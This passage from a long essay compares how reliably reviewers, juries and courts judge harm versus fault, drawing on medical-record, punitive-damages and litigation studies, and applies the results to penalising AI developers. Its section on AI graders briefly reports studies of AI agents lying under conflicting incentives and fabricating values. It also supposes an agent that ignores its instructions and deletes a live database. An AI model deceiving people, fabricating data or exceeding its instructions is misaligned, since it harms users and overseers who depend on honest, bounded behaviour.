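The tendency to agree more about harm than about fault looks weaker in studies that examine causation closely. Localio and colleagues (1996), in *Identifying adverse events caused by medical care*, analysed 7,533 pairs of independent reviews of New York hospital records by 127 doctors. In 12.9% of the pairs, the two doctors were in extreme disagreement about whether care had injured the patient. Both found such an injury in only 10%.

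Doctors also differed widely in how often they found injuries. Even after adjustment for the records each received, the share in which a doctor saw at least slight evidence of an injury from care ranged from 9.9% to 43.7%. Localio and colleagues were partly interested in proposals for no-fault compensation, which would pay injured patients without asking whether anyone was careless. Such payments would depend almost entirely on harm, and a patient's chance of receiving one could depend heavily on which doctor read the file.

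The doctors agreed most about wound infections and least about injuries they attributed to a failure to diagnose or treat. To judge those injuries, a reviewer has to imagine how the patient would have done with care that nobody gave. Failures to help are hard to classify under the philosophers' definitions of harm, and they seem to be hard for doctors to classify from real medical records too.

In *Retrospective medical record evaluation* (2012), Verelst, Jacques and colleagues had two teams review 1,515 records from eight Belgian hospitals for five complications, including pressure ulcers, pneumonia from ventilators and infected surgical wounds. One team thought that health care had very probably caused 95.5% of the complications it found, while the other thought so for 38.9%. The teams were closer on preventability, which the first rated high in 83.1% of cases and the second in 51.7%. These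 figures are rates, not kappas, so they do not show how often the teams agreed on a particular patient. But a hospital that paid for every complication its care had very probably caused would owe more than twice as much per hundred complications under the first team's judgments as under the second's.

"Harm" covers several findings. A patient's wound infection may be obvious when it is much less clear that the surgeon caused it. *Adverse events at the end of life of hospital patients*, a Dutch study of patients who died in hospital, separates two stages of review. Reviewers first looked for triggers, which are warning signs in the record that something may have gone wrong. When one reviewer found a trigger, the other did too 97.4% of the time, but the figure was only 63.0% for findings that care had injured the patient. Triggers may simply be very common in such records, which would make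 agreement on them easier. When one reviewer found no trigger or no injury, the other agreed about 75% of the time at both stages. Still, the drop from 97.4% to 63.0% is what one would expect if people can agree on the signs of harm more easily than on its cause.

### Why discussion does not settle it

Jurors discuss a case before they decide. To test whether discussion corrects individual mistakes, Hofer and colleagues had their doctors discuss each record in pairs and rate it again. On whether care had caused the abnormality, agreement within a pair rose from 0.46 to 0.71, but agreement between doctors from different pairs rose only from 0.36 to 0.40. Agreement on quality rose from 0.35 to 0.58 within pairs and from 0.14 to 0.17 across them.

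The partners had persuaded each other without moving noticeably closer to other doctors' views. Zegers, de Bruijne and colleagues (2009), in *The inter-rater agreement of retrospective assessments of adverse events does not improve*, found something similar in the Dutch national study of injuries from care. Kappa was 0.64 between two doctors who reviewed a record independently, but 0.25 between two separate pairs who reviewed the same record and each settled their own differences first. The second figure comes from only 119 records, compared with 4,272 for the first, but it gives no sign that a pair is more reliable than one doctor.

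A stable group of assessors can also develop consistent habits over time that another group does not share. In *Adverse Drug Events in Older Hospitalized Patients*, a team of experts looked for injuries from medicines and repeated the search a year later. The kappa between its two sets of findings was 0.74, but the kappa between different reviewers was only 0.24. The Maastricht committee's kappa of 0.64 on injury also came from the same members discussing the cases both times.

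Reported consensus can therefore be misleading. In *A framework to assess patient-reported adverse outcomes arising during hospitalization*, three reviewers judged whether medical care was responsible for bad outcomes that patients had reported after leaving hospital. Their kappa was 0.14 to 0.33 at first and 0.62 to 0.76 after they rated cases again. In *Prevalence of Adverse Events in Mexico*, reviewers initially agreed on 85.7% of 35 records, with a kappa of 0.59, and agreed on all of them after further review. Neither final figure is a guide to what new reviewers would have found. For the same reason, a jury's unanimity is weak evidence that a second jury would have reached the same verdict.

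### Agreement is not accuracy

Low agreement limits accuracy. When two reviewers give opposite answers to a question with one right answer, one of them is wrong, so their average error rate is at least half the rate at which they disagree. The Maastricht committee contradicted itself on the presence of an injury in 9 of 50 records, so at least 9 of its 100 judgments were wrong. On preventability, it contradicted itself in 8 of 23 cases, so at least 8 of its 46 judgments (17%) were wrong.

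Reviewers can agree with one another and still be wrong. If they all assume that kidney failure after a large dose of a toxic antibiotic must be due to the antibiotic, they will all be wrong whenever the infection was responsible. Autopsies or direct observation of care could expose such shared mistakes, but the researchers who pooled the studies up to 2015 found none that had checked the record reviews against such evidence. The studies can therefore show how repeatable doctors' findings about harm are, but not whether those findings are true or closer to the truth than findings about fault.

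Forster, O'Rourke and Shojania (2007), in *Combining ratings from multiple physician reviewers helped to overcome the uncertainty*, used a statistical model to estimate accuracy indirectly. They concluded that relying on one reviewer tends to overstate the likelihood that something went wrong, and that combining several reviewers' ratings is more accurate. This supports using several independent assessors, which is different from using several who confer.

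The studies also don't show how well courts find harm in general. Hospital patients are already ill, so the cause of a setback is often unclear, and reviewers would presumably have agreed far more about a crushed laptop. But a trial is harder in other respects, since each side chooses experts who will support it, whereas the doctors in these studies worked for researchers. Files of closed malpractice claims, which record what was paid, are a better guide to how courts and insurers behave.

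### Shared outrage and erratic awards

A harm-based sanction also needs an amount, and assessors who agree about what happened may still name very different sums. In *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards*, Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein (1998) gave people eligible for jury service descriptions of personal injury cases and asked them about punitive damages. The participants largely agreed on how outrageous the defendant's actions were and how severely to punish them. Their dollar awards were far more erratic, and remained so when individual answers were combined into artificial juries.

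The difference lies mainly in the scale. *Assessing Punitive Damages* (Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade, 1997) reported that judgments were fairly uniform on a scale from 0 to 6 but unpredictable in dollars, which have no upper limit. Suppose three jurors all rate a company's conduct at 4 out of 6, but one values each point at $25,000, another at $250,000 and the third at $2.5 million. Their awards will be $100,000, $1 million and $10 million, even though they agree about the conduct.

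Real juries have differed as sharply. Harvard Law School's *Punitive Damages*, a notice for a book on the research, describes two Alabama juries that heard identical cases against the carmaker BMW before the same judge. One awarded $4 million in punitive damages and the other awarded nothing. The same three researchers later studied more than 500 mock juries with over 3,000 members and found that deliberation made awards less predictable, because it made large awards much larger and small awards smaller.

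Erratic awards need not distort a company's incentives if they are right on average, but these experiments give little reason to expect that they are. The three imaginary jurors' awards average $3.7 million, almost all of it from the juror who happened to attach the largest sum to each point. Nothing connects that average to the harm or the risk. Kahneman and colleagues also found that awards depended strongly on the size of the defendant's firm, which is the kind of systematic error Filan had raised with Weil.

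These results weaken the case for Weil's punitive damages for near misses more than the case for ordinary compensation. Jurors adding up hospital bills have figures to work from, so they would presumably differ less. The results also count against the idea that people agree about harm and argue about conduct, since here they agreed about conduct but set widely different sums. However, they were judging written descriptions in which nobody disputed what the defendant had done.

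A court could ask jurors for a rating and convert it to dollars on a fixed schedule. That would make awards more consistent, but the payment would then depend on the jurors' view of the defendant's behaviour.

### How well graders of AI agree

Graders of AI systems usually judge conduct, and how well they agree depends heavily on what they must decide. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six people judged whether AI responses broke particular rules. Two of them independently checked each of 90 responses for one specified violation, and they agreed 88.9% of the time (kappa 0.76). An AI grader agreed with the human graders almost as well (kappa 0.71).

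Graders can also agree closely about deception when they know the facts. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), two people used the dialogue and the relevant policy facts to label 60 items for lies, then settled their differences. The best AI grader matched their consensus with a kappa of 0.815, but most of the AI graders tested did not meet the researchers' standard. The kappa measures agreement with labels the two people had already reconciled.

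Agreement was lower when graders had to apply broad principles. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Sleight and colleagues generated requests that set two reasonable values against each other. One request asked for a paragraph assuring a company's board, with no caveats, that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its IT costs. Three leading AI models of the time then judged whether OpenAI's models had complied with the Model Spec, OpenAI's published account of how its models should behave. Each pair of graders agreed about 70% of the time, and the kappa across all three was 0.42. Much of the disagreement came from different readings of the principles.

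Such disagreement can greatly change the overall result. Among the requests on which OpenAI's models differed most, a majority of the three graders faulted all five models on 9.7%. When any one grader's objection was enough, the figure was 49.4%. A developer facing a sanction based on these grades would care a great deal about how the evaluator combined them.

Factual questions about conduct can also be difficult. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), four experts read transcripts of AI agents working together. Their agreement on whether the agents had made up values was only 0.398 (kappa), although it was higher on three other questions. The transcripts were long, and the experts had different thresholds for what counted as a fabrication. Doctors looking for injuries in a thick hospital file face a similar task.

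Narrow criteria produce some of the highest agreement. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), graders checked software designs, rather than conduct, against a list of specific requirements. Kappa was 0.836 across nine AI judgments and 0.75 between two human reviewers. Kappas from different studies are only roughly comparable, because the share of positive cases and the difficulty of the material vary. Even so, graders of AI conduct often agree at least as well as doctors do about injuries from medical care. How broad the question is seems to matter more than whether it concerns harm or conduct.

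AI graders can also agree on a doubtful answer. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested models against a passage in OpenAI's Model Spec about preventing imminent harm, which told the assistant to offer generic advice and disclaim expertise. The graders marked responses as violations for explaining how to perform CPR, although CPR could save the person's life. Ahmed and colleagues blamed the wording of the rule, which the graders had followed too literally. Adding more graders of the same kind would have increased agreement without making the verdict more sensible.

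### Bad outcomes lower the marks for conduct

An assessor's views of harm and fault can affect each other, although the comparison so far has treated them as separate findings. For example, an evaluator who knows that someone was badly hurt may judge the same behaviour more harshly.

*Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care* (Caplan, Posner and Cheney, 1991) tested this with 112 practising anaesthesiologists and 21 real cases in which an anaesthetic had gone wrong. The researchers wrote a second version of each case, changing only whether the patient's injury was temporary or permanent. The anaesthesiologists, who did not know the study's purpose, rated the care as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge.

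When the researchers changed a temporary injury to a permanent one, the share of ratings that called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points. When they changed a permanent injury to a temporary one, it rose by 28 points. The effect was statistically significant in 15 of the 21 pairs. The care was the same in both versions, so the doctors' ratings of conduct depended partly on whether the injury happened to be permanent.

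Baron and Hershey's (1988) experiments on medical decisions and gambles address a possible defence of the doctors, that a terrible outcome hints at a mistake the summary left out. Participants understood that they had all the relevant information available to the decision maker, so they could learn nothing more about the quality of the choice from the outcome. They still rated the thinking as better, and the decision maker as more competent, when things turned out well. Those whom the researchers asked said that outcomes should not count.

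Radiologists who know what happened to a patient interpret the chest X-ray differently from those who do not, according to AHRQ PSNet, a patient-safety site run by a US government agency. The site recommends hiding the patient's outcome from anyone classifying a diagnostic mistake.

An evaluator of AI conduct can often follow that advice. The hospital could give a reviewer the agent's instructions and commands without mentioning the woman on dialysis. This works best for routine checks that include uneventful days, because a reviewer called in after an accident will guess that something went badly. But in a negligence claim, the claimant has to prove an injury, so the people who judge the defendant's care usually know how badly it ended. Under strict liability the court has less need to judge care, which is an advantage of basing the sanction on harm.

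### Blame raises the estimate of harm

Judgments of fault also affect judgments of harm. *Intentional Harms Are Worse, Even When They're Not* (Ames and Fiske, 2013) described identical losses to different groups of participants and varied only whether somebody had caused the loss on purpose. One experiment had 80 participants, according to Scientific American's *A "Blame Bias" Distorts Our Judgment*. They read about a chief executive whose poor investment cost employees part of their pay. Some read that the investment was a mistake, and others that the executive had deliberately invested badly so that employees would work harder. The second group thought the pay cut did more damage to the employees and their families, although the sum was the same.

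Other experiments left little room for interpretation. Participants read about a town that had run short of water, then watched a rapid series of losses appear on a screen, such as $80 for medical supplies and $600 for crops, and estimated the total. The Association for Psychological Science's *Intent to Harm* reports that people who believed a drought was responsible came within about $100 of the right figure, while those who believed a man had diverted the water on purpose overestimated it by about $2,200. The error persisted when participants were paid for accuracy, and when they were given a separate space for punitive damages, where they could have expressed disapproval without changing their estimate.

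A court has documents and time to add them up, so it should not make arithmetic errors this large. The experiments matter more for losses that have no invoice, such as pain, because a fact-finder has no correct total to check against. They also fit Ramakrishnan's observation about awards for pain and suffering.

Legal training does not seem to remove the effect. *The impact of legal expertise on moral decision-making biases* (Baez, Patiño-Sáenz and colleagues, 2020) compared 45 criminal judges, 60 criminal attorneys and 64 people without legal training. Participants read short stories in which one character hurt another, and rated the severity of the harm from 1 to 9. The accidental and deliberate stories covered the same range of injuries, but all three groups rated the deliberate harm as more severe.

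Baez and colleagues describe the legal experts (judges and attorneys) as less biased because the experts rated accidental harm as less severe than the untrained group did. But the two groups' ratings of deliberate harm did not differ, so if the injuries were equivalent, the gap between the ratings for accidental and deliberate harm was wider for the experts. Gruesome descriptions, however, made untrained participants judge the acts as morally worse and had no significant effect on the experts.

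Intent may matter in AI cases even when nobody can say whether the system had any. A fact-finder may put a higher value on lost records after reading an agent's written admission that it ignored its instructions than after reading about a failed disk. The payment would then depend partly on a judgment of conduct, when it is supposed to depend only on harm.

Courts can limit the effect by dividing a trial into stages. Under strict liability, one panel could value the loss without hearing why the agent deleted the database, much as a safety reviewer could grade the deletion without hearing about the patient. This separation would not work for the punitive damages Weil proposes, because they depend on what the developer should have known.

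## Which harms reach a court, and which way the errors lean

Mistaken awards can still give a company the right incentives if the errors average out over all the harm it causes. But the company pays nothing for harm that never reaches a court, so it could pay too little overall even if courts valued every case before them perfectly.

### From injury to claim

*The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1980) describes how an injury becomes a claim. People have to recognise that something has injured them ("naming"), hold somebody responsible for it ("blaming"), and ask that person or organisation for a remedy ("claiming"). One example is asbestosis, a lung disease caused by asbestos. Shipyard workers who installed insulation used to regard breathlessness after a decade in the job as normal, and they had no reason to claim until they came to see it as a problem.

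Most potential disputes disappear in these early steps, according to Felstiner and colleagues, and the responsible party may control the information people need to notice an injury. In the hospital case, the woman would know that her kidneys had failed, but she might blame the infection. To blame the agent's supplier, she would have to learn that her record was missing when the doctor chose the dose.

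Professionals who are present when harm occurs also overlook it. For *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) examined how hospitals had handled injuries identified in an earlier federal review. That review covered 770 patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people, and found 299 harm events, according to Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025). Hospitals answered questions about 266 of these events. Their incident systems had missed 49%, and it was unclear from the answers whether the systems had captured another 16%. The equivalent figure for missed events in 2012 was higher, at 86%, TechTarget reported.

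These figures show that recognising harm takes judgment, but not how often victims notice it, since a patient may notice an injury that the hospital's system misses. In 46% of the unrecorded events, staff had not thought of what happened as harm, according to Open Minds' *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half Of Patient Harm Events Among Medicare Beneficiaries*. Hospitals also reported only 5 of the 15 recorded events that official rules required them to report to outside authorities, according to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*.

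### Negligent injuries and claims in New York

The Harvard Medical Practice Study measured how many negligent injuries lead to a claim. In *Relation between malpractice claims and adverse events due to negligence*, Localio, Lawthers, Brennan and colleagues (1991) randomly sampled 31,429 patients treated in New York hospitals in 1984. Trained staff checked the records for 18 warning signs. Two doctors then judged each flagged record independently, and a third settled disagreements. An injury counted if medical care at least partly caused it and it lengthened the hospital stay or left the patient disabled on discharge.

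The researchers then searched the state's malpractice files for claims by the same patients. The table gives the results from the full article, which the Congressional Record reprinted in 1995.

| What the review of the record found | Patients | Claims | Estimated claim rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning sign | 22,378 | 12 | 0.045% |
| A warning sign, but no injury from care | 6,275 | 14 | 0.18% |
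| An injury from care was possible but unlikely | 335 | 3 | 0.30% |
| An injury from care, without negligence | 853 | 10 | 0.79% |
| An injury from negligent care | 280 | 8 | 1.53% |

The rates are weighted estimates for the whole state, so they differ from claims divided by patients. The rate for negligent injuries is imprecise because it is based on eight claims, but the top of its margin of error is only 3.2%.

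Across the state, there were about 27,200 negligent injuries and 3,570 claims, a ratio of 7.6 to 1. But far fewer than one in eight negligent injuries led to a claim, because most claims came from patients in whom the reviewers had found no negligent injury.

Claims did carry some information about negligence. Patients with negligent injuries were about 34 times as likely to claim as patients whose records showed no warning sign, but the second group was so much larger that it produced more claims. The 39 claims without a finding of negligent injury were not necessarily groundless. One expert's opinion can support a lawsuit, whereas the study usually required a majority, and some patients were complaining about earlier outpatient visits.

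Localio and colleagues estimated that about 5,400 patients a year suffered moderate to severe disability from clearly negligent care but never claimed, which is more than the total number of claims. They suggested that health insurance may have covered the costs, and that patients may not have recognised the negligence or may not have wanted to damage their relationship with a doctor. Lawyers also tend to accept only cases that they will probably win and that will pay enough to cover their costs.

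### Whose injuries go unclaimed

Studdert, Thomas and colleagues (2000), in *Negligent Care and Malpractice Claiming Behavior in Utah and Colorado*, did the same with 14,700 records from 1992. These states had far fewer claims per doctor than New York, but the pattern was similar. Of the patients injured by negligence, 97% did not sue. Of the 18 claims that matched a record, the reviewers found no negligence in 14 and no injury from care in 10.

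In Colorado, the researchers compared negligently injured patients who had not claimed with people who had. The non-claimants were older (60 on average, compared with 41), poorer and less badly hurt. After the researchers adjusted for other differences, the odds of being a non-claimant were seven times as high for people aged 75 or over as for adults under 45.

Lawyers' fees help explain this. American injury lawyers usually take a share of the award, and lost earnings often make up much of it. A retired patient has few earnings to lose, so a lawyer may turn the case down even if the negligence is clear. The error would be systematic, because a company whose product injures mainly retired people would pay less than one whose product does the same physical damage to people in well-paid jobs.

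The pattern may not hold for every kind of injury. *Injury, Liability, and the Decision to File a Medical Malpractice Claim*, a study of families and their children's injuries, found that income and the mother's education made no difference to the chance of a claim. Families were much more likely to claim when reviewing doctors thought there had been negligence and when the injury was serious.

### Claims when nobody has to prove fault

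These American patients would have had to prove negligence, which may have deterred many of them from making claims. A harm-based sanction removes that obstacle, so it might bring in more claims. New Zealand offers a partial test because its national scheme compensates injured patients without a lawsuit.

Bismark, Brennan and colleagues (2006), in *Claiming behaviour in a no-fault system of medical injury*, matched the scheme's claims to a national review of hospital records. According to the Commonwealth Fund's *Claiming Behaviour in a No-Fault System of Medical Injury*, only 2.9% of eligible patients had claimed, and elderly, poor, Maori and Pacific patients were less likely to claim. *Few patients seek compensation for medical injuries*, a US government summary, notes that the rate was very close to those in New York, Utah and Colorado and consistent with estimates from Denmark, which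 also has a no-fault scheme.

Until 2005, New Zealand's no-fault scheme required patients to show either negligence or an injury that was both rare and severe, according to *A Truly No-Fault Approach to Treatment Injury Cover in Accident Compensation*. *No-Fault Compensation for Treatment Injury in New Zealand* reports that claims and the share accepted both rose after the country dropped these conditions. Simpler rules therefore seem to help. But the 2.9% refers to patients who already qualified for payment, so strict liability alone would probably leave many harms unclaimed.

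### Which claims lead to payment

Errors can also occur after a victim files a claim. In *Claims, Errors, and Compensation Payments in Medical Malpractice Litigation*, Studdert, Mello and colleagues (2006) had doctors review 1,452 closed claims from five American insurers. The reviewers found no injury in 3% of the claims and no medical error in 37%.

Payment matched the reviewers' judgment in 73% of claims. Insurers or courts paid 653 of the 889 claims that involved an injury from error, and refused most claims that did not. Wrongful refusals were more common than wrongful payments. About 16% of all claims involved an error but received nothing, while about 10% received payment without an error or an injury.

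The difference is larger when measured in money. Payments on the 145 paid claims that involved an injury but no error averaged $313,205, or about $45 million in total. The 236 unpaid claims that involved an error would have cost about $123 million at the average payment for claims with an error, $521,560. The comparison is rough, because the unpaid claims may have been smaller or harder to prove.

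The reviewers could see whether each claim had been paid, which may have influenced their judgments and made payments look more accurate than they were. They were also judging error, which is close to negligence but not the same. Claims took an average of five years from injury to close, and legal and administrative costs came to 54 cents for every dollar of compensation.

The small share of claims without an injury suggests that claimants rarely invent harm and that fault is what is in doubt. The reviewers also agreed more closely about injury (kappa 0.78) than about error (0.63). Both results favour basing sanctions on harm. But the reviewers first identified a bad outcome and then judged whether an error had caused it, so a patient whose cancer spread despite good care could count as injured without error. Their judgments about error therefore also covered causation, which a court still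 has to decide under strict liability. In New York, and in Utah and Colorado, reviewers asked separately whether care had caused an injury, and in more than half of the claims they concluded that it probably had not.

Taragin and colleagues (1992) studied 8,231 cases closed by a doctor-owned insurer in New Jersey. The insurer paid in 91% of the cases it had privately rated indefensible and 21% of those it had rated defensible. Severe injuries led to payment slightly more often than mild ones (47% against 39%), and among jury verdicts there was no difference. Sympathy for badly hurt patients therefore seems to have had little effect on whether they were paid, although it may have affected how much they received.

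The high payment rate for indefensible cases partly reflects the insurer's policy of using the ratings to decide which cases to settle. Most of the claimants whom the reviewers thought deserving lost when they went to trial. Juries found for the claimant in 42% of the indefensible cases they decided, close to the 43% of verdicts that claimants won in the cases Studdert and colleagues attributed to error. The cases that reached a jury were probably harder to prove, since strong cases usually settle.

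### Whiplash in Saskatchewan

Harm that depends on the victim's own report may lead to errors in the other direction. For example, doctors diagnose whiplash, a neck injury common in car crashes, largely from what patients tell them, because current tests cannot reliably detect minor damage to soft tissue. *A model to differentiate WAD patients and people with abnormal pain behaviour* describes the condition as hard to diagnose and easy to simulate.

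On 1 January 1995, the Canadian province of Saskatchewan replaced its tort system for traffic injuries with a no-fault system that did not pay for pain and suffering. In *Effect of eliminating compensation for pain and suffering* (2000), Cassidy, Carroll and colleagues compared 7,462 whiplash claims from before and after the change.

| Period | Claims per 100,000 people | Median time from injury to closure |
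|---|---|---|
| July to December 1994, tort | 417 | 433 days |
| January to June 1995, no-fault | 302 | 194 days |
| July to December 1995, no-fault | 296 | 203 days |

Comparing the same months of 1994 and 1995 also gives a fall of 29%, so the seasons do not explain it. The reform probably did not prevent that many neck injuries, so it must have changed who claimed. Some people may have stopped inventing or exaggerating symptoms, which would mean that the tort system had counted too much harm. Others with real but minor pain may have decided that a claim was no longer worth the trouble, in which case the new system counted too little.

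Cassidy and colleagues took the faster closures as a sign that patients recovered sooner. A later study of 5,398 of the claimants, *Association between neck pain intensity, physical functioning, depressive symptomatology and time-to-claim-closure*, gives this some support. Under both systems, people with less pain and better physical functioning closed their claims sooner. But the new system could also have made claims close earlier at every level of recovery, because claimants still in pain had less reason to keep a claim open once payment for pain had ended. Another objection, published by MPA Media in a trade paper for chiropractors, who have an interest in treating these patients, was that insurers could shorten claims by controlling when they closed.

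The reform may have changed both reporting and recovery. If a long dispute about pain makes the pain last longer, some of the harm under the tort system was real but partly caused by the compensation process. Claims data alone cannot separate these effects, because they leave out injured people who never claimed. Still, recorded harm changed by more than a quarter when the payment rules changed, so the facts of the crashes alone did not determine it.

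### Which way the total leans

Errors in the cases that courts hear can lean the opposite way from errors in a company's total bill. Rasmusen (1995), in *Predictable and Unpredictable Error in Tort Awards*, points out that victims are more likely to sue if they can predict that the court will overestimate their loss.

For example, suppose three victims each lose $100,000, and a court would award them $50,000, $100,000 and $150,000. The court's errors average zero. If suing costs $80,000 and each victim can predict the award, the first won't sue. The other two awards average $125,000, which is 25% too high. But the company pays $250,000 for $300,000 of harm, which is 17% too little.

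Rasmusen shows that a court should reduce its awards to allow for this selection if it does not know what losses are typical. In the example, cutting both awards to $100,000 would make each one accurate, but the company would then pay for only two-thirds of the harm it caused. A court that aims for accuracy in each case can therefore worsen the company's incentives.

In the earlier $100 million example, the developer drops a worthwhile precaution if only half of such harms lead to payment. A single disaster of that size would be hard to miss, so the New York claim rate is a poor guide to how often one would lead to a claim. The same loss spread over 20,000 people at $5,000 each might go largely unclaimed, unless they could sue as a group.

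Offsetting the missed cases with higher penalties would be hard. At New York's estimated claim rate of 1.53%, courts would have to multiply each payment by about 65. At the top of that rate's margin of error, the multiplier would be about 31, and at the bottom, where nobody claims, no multiplier would be large enough. A large multiplier would also inflate payments for unfounded claims, which the company could not prevent by taking precautions.

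The medical evidence suggests that courts miss much more harm than they invent. The evidence from Saskatchewan shows that this may not be true of symptoms that only the claimant can check. The errors differ by type of injury and victim, and there is no good reason to expect them to cancel out.

### Sampling conduct at random

If an AI company keeps complete logs, an evaluator of conduct can choose sessions at random and check whether the agent followed its instructions, without waiting for a complaint or for anyone to be hurt. If the agent breaks a rule in 2% of sessions, a random sample of 1,000 should contain about 20 violations, enough to estimate the rate at roughly 1% to 3%. The estimate does not depend on whether the people affected are old, poor or unaware of what happened.

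Random sampling also makes the penalty easier to set, which is an advantage of judging conduct. An evaluator who chooses to check one session in 50 knows that it will miss 98% of violations and can multiply the penalty for each one it finds by 50. A court has to guess what share of harms it misses.

In principle, an institution could sample harm in the same way. The Harvard researchers did this and found 280 negligent injuries in their sample, only eight of which had led to claims. But they needed access to patients' records and had to decide what had caused each injury. The hospital's agent logs its commands, but evidence of the woman's kidney failure is in a medical file that the agent's supplier may never see.

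Sampling works badly for rare events. If an agent deletes a live database once in 100,000 sessions, a random sample of 1,000 has only about a 1% chance of including the deletion, whereas the customer will probably complain within minutes. Sampling also does not correct the evaluator's biases, since a reviewer who trusts confident explanations will trust them in every session. An evaluator who reviews only the incidents that staff report depends on people noticing and reporting problems, just as a court depends on victims to bring claims.

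## Whether a litigant can shift what a court finds

Courts can misjudge harm when victims never claim or when nobody can check a symptom. A litigant can also cause errors deliberately, by choosing sympathetic experts, outspending its opponent or withholding records. Deliberate errors threaten harm-based sanctions more than ordinary inaccuracy does, because errors that a company can push in its own favor do not average out.

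### Two formulas for the chance of winning

Economists study this with a litigation success function, a formula that gives the chance of winning a case from its true merits and each side's effort. Hirshleifer and Osborne (2001), in *Truth, Effort, and the Legal Battle*, proposed one that depends on how far the defendant was really at fault and on what both sides invest in the case. In a simple version, the claimant's chance of winning is

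p = Fx / (Fx + (1 − F)y)

where F is the merit of the claim, from 0 to 1, x is the claimant's effort and y is the defendant's. Effort covers anything a party can buy that might persuade a court, such as lawyers' time, expert reports or arguments drafted by AI.

Suppose F is 0.8. If both sides spend the same amount, the claimant wins 80% of the time, which matches the merit of the claim. If the defendant spends ten times as much as the claimant, the claimant's chance of winning falls to 29%, and at a hundred times as much it falls to 4%.

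These figures assume that effort has an exponent of 1. If spending sways the court less, the formula can use the square roots of x and y, and the claimant wins 56% of the time against an opponent who spends ten times as much. If the formula uses their squares, the claimant wins only 4% of the time against the same opponent. Hirshleifer and Osborne concluded that whether courts achieve justice depends on how decisive effort is compared with true fault.

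A defendant will not always want to outspend the claimant. *Standards of Proof and Civil Litigation* (Guerra, Luppi and Parisi, 2019) analyses a similar contest in which both sides have the same sum at stake and are equally good at turning money into arguments. When each side responds to the other as best it can, both spend the same amount, so the result depends on the merits and the standard of proof. In the simple formula above, with a $100 million claim and F at 0.8, each side would spend $16 million and the claimant would win 80% of the time. The parties would waste $32 million between them, but their spending would not distort the result.

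Companies often have more at stake than the person suing them. If losing one case would also mean losing nine similar ones, the defendant has ten times as much at stake as the claimant. Under the simple formula, it will then spend ten times as much, which lowers the claimant's chance of winning to 29%. A developer that sells the same AI agent to thousands of customers would be in this position whenever one of them sued.

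Osório and Luppi (2019), in *Argumentation Quantity and Quality*, argue that even unlimited effort may not guarantee a win. In the simplest version of their formula, the claimant's chance is

p = (ax + (1 − b)y) / (x + y)

where a is the share of the claimant's argument that is solid and b is the same for the defendant. The opponent can exploit the rest. If only 60% of the defendant's case is solid, the claimant can turn the other 40% against it, and a defendant that argues more also gives the claimant more to work with.

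| Defendant's effort compared with the claimant's | Claimant's chance, Hirshleifer and Osborne (F = 0.8) | Claimant's chance, Osório and Luppi (a = 0.9, b = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 80% | 65% |
| 10 times | 29% | 45% |
| 100 times | 4% | Just over 40% |
| Without limit | Approaches zero | Never below 40% |

The two columns start at different levels because the formulas define merit differently, but the important difference is how far they fall. Under the first formula, a rich enough defendant can escape almost any claim, while under the second it can shift the result only within a range set by the quality of the arguments.

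It therefore matters a great deal which formula is closer to real courts, and Osório and Luppi's case for theirs is mainly theoretical. Under the English rule, where the loser pays the winner's legal costs, the usual version of the older formula implies that no dispute would reach trial, although many do. Osório and Luppi's formula avoids this problem, but that doesn't show that 40%, or any other figure, is a real limit on influence.

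They also treat a and b as fixed, while acknowledging that effort could improve them. A defendant might raise b from 0.6 to 0.95 by finding an expert who can cover a weak point, or by keeping a damaging log out of court. The claimant's minimum chance would then fall from 40% to 5%. How far money can shift a finding depends largely on how much of the evidence the parties cannot control.

### When influence costs less than safety

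The developer in the earlier example has a 10% chance of causing $100 million of harm and could halve that chance with a $4 million precaution. Suppose the developer could also spend $1 million on influence that would cut any award against it by 40%.

| Developer's choice | Spending | Expected payment | Developer's total cost | Expected harm to others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $0 | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
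| Precaution | $4 million | $5 million | $9 million | $5 million |
| Influence | $1 million | $6 million | $7 million | $10 million |
| Both | $5 million | $3 million | $8 million | $5 million |

The developer buys influence and skips the precaution. Influence also makes the precaution less valuable, because once awards fall to $60 million, the precaution saves only $3 million and costs $4 million. With these numbers, the precaution is the cheapest choice if influence would cut awards by less than 20%, and influence alone is cheapest if it would cut them by more.

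Whether a 40% cut is realistic depends on the success function. Under Hirshleifer and Osborne's formula with F at 0.8, a developer that achieves the cut by lowering the claimant's chance of winning must spend a little over four times as much as the claimant. Under Osório and Luppi's formula, with the values in the table, no amount of spending would be enough, because the cut would take the claimant's chance from 65% to 39%, which is below the formula's minimum.

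Influencing the court's finding may cost even less than the example suggests. The developer has to pay for a precaution before it knows whether harm will occur, but it can hire lawyers and experts afterwards. If it spends the $1 million only when harm occurs, influence costs $100,000 on average, and the developer's total expected cost falls to $6.1 million.

A court that knew about the 40% cut could restore the incentive by raising its awards to about $167 million. But a developer that didn't buy influence would then pay far more than the harm it caused, so every developer would have a reason to buy influence.

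The claimant's lawyers and experts can also raise the award. If they raise the reduced award by 40%, to $84 million, the precaution saves $4.2 million and is once again worth buying. This is the best argument for adversarial trials, but it holds only if both sides have similar resources and the claimant's effort goes into proving real harm. A company cannot prevent invented claims by taking more care.

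### Experts who lean towards the side that hired them

Hiring experts is the most direct lawful way to influence a finding. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) tested whether being hired changes an expert's opinion. They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders' files on two standard risk tests. Some believed they were working for the prosecution, and others for the defence.

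Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* describes how the experts were deceived. They received free training in the tests and returned three weeks later to score files, at $100 each, for what they thought was a large legal case. A retired lawyer spent 15 minutes with them, posing as a prosecution lawyer to half and a defence lawyer to the rest. Only four of the 108 guessed that the case was not real.

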